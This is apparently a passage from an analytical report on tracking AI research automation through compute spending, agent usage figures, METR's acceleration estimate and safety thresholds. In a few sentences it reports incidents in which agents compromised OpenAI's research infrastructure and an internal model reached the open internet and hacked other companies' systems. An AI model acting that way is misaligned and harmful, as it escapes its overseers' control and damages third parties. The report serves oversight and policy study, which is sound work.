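Growth this fast also can't last, because a hundredfold rise in six months means doubling about every four weeks, and at that rate a share of 5% would reach 100% in about four months. A large multiple therefore mostly indicates that the share started near zero. OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so an alarm triggered by the hundredfold rise would have gone off before the company's own.

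The same post says internal use of agents grew only about 22-fold, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If OpenAI's research compute also grew, the compute for coding inference rose more than a hundredfold, at least 4.5 times the growth in tokens.

Part of the gap probably arises because the token figure covers teams such as sales and finance as well as research. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher produced more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with a 13-fold increase for the median employee in a legal role. Researchers may also have moved to larger models that need more compute per token. Part of the rise in the share could also reflect a bookkeeping change rather than extra use, if OpenAI moved its researchers'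 agents from chips that serve customers to chips it counts as research compute.

Customers' use of agents also grew, which affects the internal-to-external inference ratio. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's internal agent use therefore grew faster than customers' use unless the average customer's use more than quadrupled. That is possible, because the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Codex is also only part of what OpenAI runs for customers, so these figures aren't enough to determine which way the ratio moved.

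### What a researcher's agents cost

Two months after the launch, OpenAI published dollar figures in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). It valued its researchers' use of coding agents at API prices, the list prices that outside programmers pay to use its models. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the October median at $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

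Two bloggers give earlier values. Tunguz (2026) puts the median at $14 a day in late March. Willison (2026) describes a chart in the September post that rises from near zero in February to about $150 in June.

| Time in 2026 | Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices |
|---|---|
| February | Near zero |
| Late March | $14 |
| June | About $150 |
| Mid-August | More than $600 |
| October | $2,400 |

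The median rose about 170-fold between late March and October. Willison guesses that a jump in late July came from researchers getting access to GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released. If so, some of the increase could be due to price, because the same work costs more on a more expensive model.

OpenAI also added up the agents' running time, counted every eight hours as one agent-workday, and compared the total with the workdays of its research staff. Until June, the agents' total was smaller than the staff's. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and in October there were 5.7. Agents can run in parallel, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four running at once at their average daily peak. An agent-workday isn't equivalent to a researcher's workday, since an agent may finish a week's coding in an hour or spend all day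 on an approach that fails.

Between mid-August and October, running time per researcher grew by about 84% while the median researcher's spending quadrupled. Agents may have used more tokens per hour, or more expensive ones. Or ordinary users may have been catching up with the heaviest users. In that case, the median would rise much faster than the total, and using it to track AI labor would overestimate the growth.

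OpenAI defines "researcher" broadly, counting everyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its data cover most but not all agent use, because the tools change quickly. If later figures cover more of those tools, some of the apparent growth will come from better measurement rather than more use.

Over 250 workdays, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, and $2,400 a day comes to $600,000. (If OpenAI's averages include weekends, the totals are $219,000 and $876,000.) Epoch AI roughly estimates that AI researchers' yearly pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a few stars, with ordinary researchers at leading companies in between. The October total of $600,000 would cover the pay of about twelve postdocs, or a fiftieth of the pay of a star earning $30 million.

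For a researcher who costs the company $1 million a year, agents would have added 15% to that cost at the August rate and 60% at the October rate. AI's share of the combined cost would have risen from 13% to 38% in about two months. That increase is much larger than any in the companies' published accounts, but it is for one hypothetical researcher in the middle of the distribution and assumes prices that OpenAI doesn't pay.

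The November report also contains evidence on whether the agents are worth their cost. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That means six people with agents are about as valuable as ten without, so if output is proportional to headcount, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

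If each member of that team costs $1 million a year, four people cost $1 million over three months. Agents for the other six would cost $0.9 million at the October median, so researchers' stated value for the agents would be close to the list price. This mildly supports the argument that spending reflects what an input contributes, but that argument depends on the value of the last dollar spent, and the survey asked about giving up agents altogether.

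### From the median researcher to the whole company

An outsider would need the total cost of the company's AI labor to calculate an internal inference share. The median at list prices is a poor estimate of that total.

When OpenAI uses its own models, it pays for chips and electricity rather than list prices. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* that the company has been earning more revenue from each dollar it spends on running models for customers, so the gap between price and cost probably changes over time. If running a model costs 40% of the list price, the median researcher's $600 of usage at list prices costs OpenAI $240. If the cost then falls to 20%, OpenAI could run twice as many agents, and its usage measured at list prices would double without any increase in actual spending.

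The list price also depends on the kind of token. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, costs $30 per million tokens of output and $5 per million tokens of input, with a 90% discount on input that the system has recently processed and stored. An agent that rereads the same code all day uses a lot of this discounted input. For $600, a researcher could buy 20 million tokens of output or 1.2 billion tokens of stored input.

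List prices are more meaningful when chips are scarce. A chip running an agent for a researcher can't serve a paying customer at the same time. The revenue OpenAI gives up is a real cost of the research, but it never appears in the company's accounts as spending.

The skewed distribution is a second obstacle. A company's total depends on the average researcher, and heavy users pull the average far above the median. The August figures set a minimum for it. At least a tenth of researchers used $7,000 or more, and another 40% used at least $600, so the average was at least

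0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940 a day

The true average was probably much higher. If agent use followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed quantities such as incomes, the average would be about $3,800, more than six times the median, and the top tenth of researchers would account for nearly three quarters of all use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day by the November report, or almost $6 million over a working year.

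An outsider also needs to know how many researchers there are. The table shows what the August figures would imply for three guesses at that number. The calculation assumes that half of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 goes to research.

| Researchers | Average daily use at list prices | Actual cost as a share of list price | Yearly cost | Share of research compute spending |
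|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $940 | 25% | $29 million | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | $3,800 | 50% | $475 million | 1.9% |
| 2,000 | $3,800 | 100% | $1.9 billion | 7.6% |

The highest result is more than sixty times the lowest, and all the results are consistent with a hundredfold rise from a very small base. Still, the figures make a share near 50% in August look unlikely. With 2,000 researchers and list prices equal to costs, that share would have required average use of $25,000 per researcher per day, while the 90th percentile was not far above $7,000. By October the share could have been several times higher than in August.

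### What the agents were doing

OpenAI's usage records give some evidence about who chooses the experiments. The company sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a classification that Epoch AI developed for AI research. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small part of the total.

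This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. But output tokens are a poor measure of influence over decisions. An agent might need millions of tokens to debug a training run and only a few hundred to recommend abandoning it. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the first stage of training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A shift toward AI contributing research ideas could matter far more than another doubling of code output, with almost no effect on the compute bill.

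Some of the work that agents took over had never had its own budget. Researchers at OpenAI began posting fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This help used to take up part of engineers' paid time. The company now pays for compute to provide it, and the engineers work on something else, so spending on AI labor can rise without any fall in spending on staff.

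Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. Agents did not reduce the number of experiments, which fits the view that AI labor and experiments are complements. The evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments with or without agents.

### How OpenAI moved compute when it restricted a model

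In the summer of 2026, OpenAI twice restricted part of its research for safety reasons. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with tighter controls and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its records show that compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Most of the reinforcement learning experiments that continued on models in the Astra class, OpenAI's most advanced, tested the new safeguards.

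On August 7, OpenAI imposed a second restriction, requiring researchers to run Astra in more secure environments because preliminary evidence suggested that it might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

Other models must have started with almost three times as many chips as Astra, because their 17.2% increase equaled 85% of the chips that Astra lost.

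| Share of the original allocation | Before August 7 | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25% | 10% |
| Other models | 75% | 87% |
| Total | 100% | 98% |

The total fell by only about 2%, although Astra lost more than half of its chips. OpenAI infers that researchers moved some of their training and experiments to models the new rules didn't cover, and says colleagues' accounts are consistent with this.

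The August figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed, over a single week. They don't include the chips that run coding agents, so they don't show whether the internal inference share changed. The July restriction had a different effect. It applied to the training service itself, and the compute in use fell. Researchers could get around a restriction on one class of models much more easily than a restriction on the tools they used for all models.

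Both restrictions would have been nearly invisible in spending figures. OpenAI rents most of its chips under long contracts and pays for them whether they train Astra, train another model or sit idle. The share of its spending that went to research would have stayed about the same in August even if the restriction had greatly slowed its most important project. A steady share is therefore poor evidence that a developer is still working on self-improvement at the same pace, and a government that asked developers to slow down couldn't check compliance from their accounts.

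A pause could even raise the internal inference share. Suppose a company uses 10% of its research chips for AI agents and 30% for reinforcement learning, then stops half of the reinforcement learning. If the freed chips sit idle and the company counts only chips in use, the agents' share rises to almost 12%. If researchers use the freed chips to run more agents, it rises to 25%. Either increase would look like faster automation, even though the company had stopped part of its research over safety concerns.

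### Anthropic's records of who does the work

Anthropic has published more about how much research work its models do than about what that work costs. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about the company's June 2026 report on its own automation, says that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent. Code output per person has grown eightfold. Lines of code are an imperfect measure of research work, because agents can write long programs where a person would write short ones, and much of AI research isn't coding.

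In September 2026, Favaro and Wright published a broader measure for Anthropic. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index weights each task by the human working time it takes, so a day-long analysis counts for more than a quick fix. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself, which could bias the result if it overestimates its own contribution.

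The 26% is a share of work, not of spending. Suppose people do 74% of a company's research work for $74 million. If AI did the other 26% at the same price per task, it would cost $26 million, or 26% of spending on research labor. At a tenth of the price, it would cost $2.6 million, or about 3%. Comparing the two shares gives an estimate of how cheap AI labor is, which would help show whether a small spending share reflects little automation or low prices.

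This kind of measure tracks automation more directly than the internal inference share does, and efficiency gains don't distort it in the same way. But someone has to judge who led each task, whereas a company can record chip time automatically. Usage records and work ratings would be more reliable together, because a company that exaggerated Claude's contribution would have trouble explaining why its agents used so little compute.

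Even accurate records of AI use don't show how much AI speeds up research. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized how Anthropic interpreted its staff's reported fourfold gain in productivity. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than that, or about fortyfold. The critique's author guesses that progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times faster, and expects a model from the AI Futures Project to put the figure at around eight. Depending on whether Anthropic's estimate or the critic's is used, a fourfold gain is about a tenth or most of what is needed to double the pace of progress.

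## Whether spending moves before AI progress speeds up

The best test so far of spending as an early warning comes from 2026, when METR measured the pace of progress at Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on its researchers' use of AI agents. Anthropic's models started improving faster in late 2025. OpenAI's use of AI labor rose sharply in spring and summer 2026, too late to warn of that change. This rise may have come slightly before the later gains that AI itself caused, but the dates are too imprecise to tell, and they come from two different companies.

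### METR's measurement at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews and accepted no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

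METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could date unreleased models by the day most employees got access to them. METR found that the best score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
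|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Same analysis, allowing for error in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices about how to analyze the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The result depends partly on unreleased internal models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, without the newest of these, was about 1.7, and that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos arrived. The internal models make a lasting change more plausible. However, Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the ratio. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less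 than its rivals do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. It is uncertain how far this applies to open-ended work.

Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR, which has had better access to a developer than any other outside team so far, had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR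 had reached a conclusion.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic staff disagreed on the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, setting up experiments faster doesn't shorten the time they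 take to run.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI deserves less than half of the credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = constant × labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

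If a company doubles both labor and compute, progress doubles. If it doubles only labor, progress rises by 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). The rest of the doubling comes from compute, although the company might never have bought that compute without the extra labor. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because Tadepalli's argument is about compute used to test ideas.

If he is right, spending on experiments would rise after AI became useful to researchers but before the full acceleration, so a rise could give some warning. Anthropic's compute bill more than doubled between the first and third quarters of 2026, but its accounts don't list spending on experiments separately.

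Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues from METR's result that AI labor roughly doubled the pace of progress without running short of compute, which rules out the strongest claims that the need to run experiments limits research. That argument is much weaker if Anthropic expanded its experiment compute along with its AI labor. Davidson still thinks a compute shortage could slow progress later.

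### An earlier speed-up without much AI labor

AI progress also sped up in 2024, when developers were almost certainly not spending much on AI systems that do research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index started rising 90% faster in April. Growth in the time horizon that METR measures sped up by 40% in October.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later models. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capabilities index, the time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The curve that predicted best overall used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times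 as fast as the others.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers hadn't focused their training on that setting. Its data also start only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change in pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

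At OpenAI, internal coding inference was at most 1% of research compute in January 2026 and presumably less in 2024, so a rise in that share couldn't have given warning of the 2024 speed-up. Davidson attributes part of the recent acceleration to progress becoming easier, as it did when developers started using reinforcement learning more heavily. A discovery of that kind can happen without any unusual spending beforehand.

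METR's baseline starts in March 2024, just before Epoch AI's index sped up, so Anthropic doubled its pace relative to a period that was already fast for the industry.

### The dates side by side

Comparing dates also requires a record of when AI became able to do research tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems.

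OpenAI used an AI system to grade earlier tasks, leaving out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But much of the agents' work still needed supervision. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

| Date | AI progress and abilities | Use of AI labor |
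|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best score on Epoch AI's index starts rising 90% faster | Probably very small |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's faster pace begins | No spending share available |
| January 2026 | | OpenAI's internal coding inference is at most 1% of research compute |
| February 2026 | | Claude leads under 1% of Anthropic's research and development |
| March 2026 | OpenAI's agents complete 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks | OpenAI's median researcher uses $14 of agents a day |
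| July 2026 | | OpenAI's internal coding inference share is 100 times its level six months earlier |
| August 2026 | | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development; OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of agents a day |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks; METR judges that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI | OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of agents a day |

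The surge in AI labor came after Anthropic's models had started to improve faster. This was also true within Anthropic, where Claude still led less than 1% of the work four months after the faster pace began. Claude could have been helping people with their own tasks by then, so AI may have contributed to the faster pace. But this order of events fits METR's view that other factors mattered a lot in late 2025.

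The part of the acceleration caused by AI seems to have grown at about the same time as the use of AI labor, so spending was closer to a coincident indicator of this part. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

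Spending probably lagged behind what AI systems could do. OpenAI's agents could already complete nearly a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks when the median researcher was using only $14 of inference a day. Use also seems to have jumped once researchers got access to a better model in late July, as Willison guessed.

Benchmark scores don't show when AI progress sped up precisely enough to rule out that spending rose shortly beforehand. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3 Opus scored about 127 in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 146 in September 2025, a gain of roughly 12.5 points a year. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 150 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of 147 to 153. An error of three points equals about three months of progress at the earlier pace. Fitting a trend to many models reduces the error, but waiting for more models takes more months.

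Even if the dates matched perfectly, that would prove little. Almost everything about AI companies grew in 2026, including staff, revenue and compute, so almost any of these would seem to rise with progress. The spending figures also come mainly from OpenAI, while METR measured the pace of progress at Anthropic. There is no record yet of a surge in a developer's internal inference that clearly came before an acceleration, or of one that no acceleration followed, so nobody can estimate how often the signal would be wrong.

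A lagging indicator can still be useful if the event takes even longer to measure. OpenAI reported its hundredfold rise in July 2026, four months before METR published its assessment. Few specialists seem to have taken the rise as a warning. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team didn't expect to find substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026.

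### Why spending could still come first

A company pays for AI labor months before the results show up in a finished model. Suppose an agent helps find a better training method in March. Researchers spend April testing it on larger models, the next big training run lasts from May through July, and employees get the new model in August. The agent's work is in the March compute bill but doesn't raise any benchmark score until August. By this reasoning, some of the AI labor that OpenAI paid for in the summer of 2026 will affect models that appear in late 2026 or in 2027.

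Plans come even earlier. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it would have to reserve the chips to run many copies of it well before then.

But a plan shows what managers expect, and they could be wrong. If OpenAI missed its 2028 goal, the plan would have been a false warning. The managers would also be reacting to how well current models perform, so benchmark scores and success rates could have provided the same information earlier. Chan and colleagues warn that many measures of automation record something that has already happened. That applies more to last month's compute bill than to next year's budget.

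Developers could publish better leading indicators than spending. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) asked for more such indicators and criticized the company's argument for overlooking that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR thought this might already have happened by mid-July. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it found it plausible that Anthropic's models at that time had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

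### When one human task sets the pace

OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Automating the last of these tasks could speed up research dramatically with almost no change in the internal inference share.

Suppose each research project at a company consists of 20 tasks. AI agents do 19 of them for $1,000 each. People do the last one, which is to decide whether the result should go into the next model. Each project also needs $100,000 of experiments, and the people who judge the results cost $500,000 a week. The company has enough chips for 100 projects a week, but its people can judge only 20.

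The company could keep its agents busy and leave most results unread, or run only as many projects as its employees can judge. The table compares both options with what happens once AI can also judge results as well as those employees and the company gives them other work.

| | Results judged per week | AI labor per week | Experiments per week | Internal inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judge, and agents run at full capacity | 20 | $1.9 million | $10 million | 15.3% |
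| People judge, and the company runs only 20 projects | 20 | $0.38 million | $2 million | 13.2% |
| AI judges | 100 | $2.0 million | $10 million | 16.0% |

The number of usable results rises fivefold whether the agents were already running at full capacity or the company had been running them below it. In the first case, total spending rises by less than 1%. In the second, it more than quadruples, but only when the research speeds up, so it gives no warning. The share rises by less than three percentage points in both cases, which is smaller than many changes unrelated to automation.

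Progress would probably rise less than fivefold, because some of the extra results would repeat each other and waiting for large training runs could become the new bottleneck. The example still shows why the early stages of automation are a poor guide to the last one. Automating the first 95% of tasks adds a lot of AI labor to the accounts, but automating the last 5% adds very little.

METR found that AI in 2026 couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

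It is also unclear how rigid the remaining human bottlenecks are. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose each project used to take one hour of coding and one hour of other work, and neither could replace the other. Even if coding took no time, a person could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase is therefore hard to explain if the other work is a strict bottleneck, unless much of the code is wasted.

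Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. If Kwa is right, researchers have been getting around the bottleneck, for example by testing ideas they would once have had to choose between. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details, along with other evidence.

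### False alarms and missed alarms

Wasteful use of AI agents could raise the internal inference share without speeding up research. Suppose the invented company from earlier starts ranking its researchers by how many tokens their agents use, and uses the ranking in promotion decisions. Researchers would have a reason to run agents overnight on tasks that nobody needs, or to send the same question to ten agents and read one answer. If this doubled internal inference from $0.5 billion to $1 billion and changed nothing else, the share would rise from 8.3% to 15.4%, about the same as the rise to 15% in the original example, where the company was buying more research.

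Failed attempts also cost money. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the company keeps trying until one works, a 23% success rate means about 4.3 attempts per completed task, while a 46% rate means about 2.2. An improvement like OpenAI's would let a company complete the same work for half the spending. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and an agent that fails once is more likely to fail again, so the true saving would be different. But a company's spending can still fall because its agents are getting better.

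Rapidly falling AI prices could cause the opposite error, a missed alarm. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose the invented company uses ten times as much AI labor after a year, at the same level of ability. Its internal inference bill would fall from $0.5 billion to about $0.38 billion. With the rest of its research budget unchanged, the share would drop from 8.3% to 6.5% despite the tenfold increase in AI labor.

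Falling costs didn't hide the surge of 2026. At Epoch AI's rate, costs fall about 3.6-fold in six months, much less than a hundredfold rise in the share. Researchers also tend to switch to the newest models instead of using old ones more cheaply. A missed alarm becomes more likely once cheap models are good enough for most research tasks and the use of AI labor grows more slowly than its price falls.

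Anthropic's measure of how much of its research Claude leads is less prone to both errors. But it weights each task by the human time involved, so an hour spent choosing the right experiment counts the same as an hour of routine debugging. The measure could therefore miss the automation of a short task that holds up all the others.

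## Thresholds that have been proposed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for research automation, and each plans stronger safeguards once its models pass them. These thresholds are based on what models can do or how fast AI is improving, not on the share of spending that goes to self-improvement. No company, government or research group appears to have proposed a numerical threshold for that share. Several groups want developers to report how they divide their research spending, which would make such a threshold possible.

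### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways.

One proposed threshold would be met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for" all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as "within a factor of 5".

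The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic would have to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic compares this rate with the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, explains much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

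Version 3.0, from February 2026, reworded the threshold to require that AI "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy updates page that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April it specified that it meant doubling the pace of progress, which is much harder.

In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a normal year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, so the combined effect grows 81-fold. If compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold to reach that pace.

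The replacement condition mentions cost, but it doesn't correspond to a particular spending share. In its second year, the invented company from earlier sections spent $8 billion on research, including $1.8 billion on staff and $1.2 billion on internal inference. If AI replaced all the staff, the internal inference share would rise from 15% to 67% if the AI cost five times as much as they did, but only to 22% if it cost a tenth as much. The share could also stay at 15%, since a company can have models able to replace its researchers without having replaced anyone.

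Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On November 10, Anthropic told investors in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

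The words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to act before an acceleration has fully happened, which a threshold based on last quarter's accounts would not. However, outsiders can't check a company's private forecast. METR had estimated five days earlier that Anthropic's pace had already roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, but that estimate covers tasks with a clear goal, while the policy refers to capabilities in general.

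Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop development, though the company says it remains free to pause if it thinks it should. The original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organization GovAI. The 2026 versions separate Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Its plans include ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development, tests of Claude's behavior, and risk reports that outside experts review.

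### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High, as Chan and colleagues quote the framework, if it helps the company's researchers as much as if each had "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical is fully automated AI research. The framework's April 2025 version gives two indicators of it. The leading indicator is a research agent better than human scientists, and the lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

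Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine learning research and recommends strong security for models that reach them. The table gives both companies' levels as of 2025.

| Threshold | Pace of AI progress | Work that AI can do | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the baseline, observed or expected | Replace all research scientists and engineers | Within a factor of 5 |
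| OpenAI, High | None | Help every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Outperform human research scientists | None |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates | Replace any Google team that works on improving AI | Roughly comparable to the team's cost |

For Anthropic and OpenAI, reaching either the pace or the ability is enough. Google DeepMind treats them as separate levels.

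OpenAI's High level is the easiest to compare with spending because it is defined in terms of a research assistant, whose salary can be estimated. If a mid-career research engineer costs $500,000 a year, then by spending, the typical OpenAI researcher already had an assistant in October 2026, when the median researcher was using agents at a rate of about $600,000 a year at list prices. But OpenAI's November survey implied that the agents were worth only about two thirds of an extra colleague to each person. A trigger based on spending would therefore have been reached in a month when one based on usefulness was not.

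### What the law requires

Three sets of rules cover how developers use their own models internally, and none of them names a spending indicator.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework that covers internal models. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, finds that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. It adds that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a 2026 incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

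The European Union's code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that the code, like the two state laws, either covers internal research use inadequately or doesn't specify which indicators to report. The AI Act requires some developers to disclose training compute, but this doesn't show how much compute they use to run AI systems as researchers.

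Two bills in the US Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, "the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. As IFP describes them, these bills also concern risks and abilities rather than budgets.

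### Proposals for reporting spending

Chan, Winter and colleagues ask governments to consider requiring developers to report a standard set of figures to governments and outside auditors. The figures would include how much research spending goes to people, to compute for experiments, and to compute for running AI systems that do research. These three amounts are enough to calculate the internal inference share.

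The authors want this split mainly to help estimate the returns to research effort, and so how likely an intelligence explosion is. To detect the start of one, they suggest other measures, including the fraction of research contributions that AI makes and how fast algorithms are improving. They leave a precise definition of the start to future work.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues are more open to using spending as a sign of automation. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and name the distribution of compute and the capital share as two of the most promising metrics for it. They don't propose a threshold for either. They say the metrics work best in combination, since none tracks automation perfectly.

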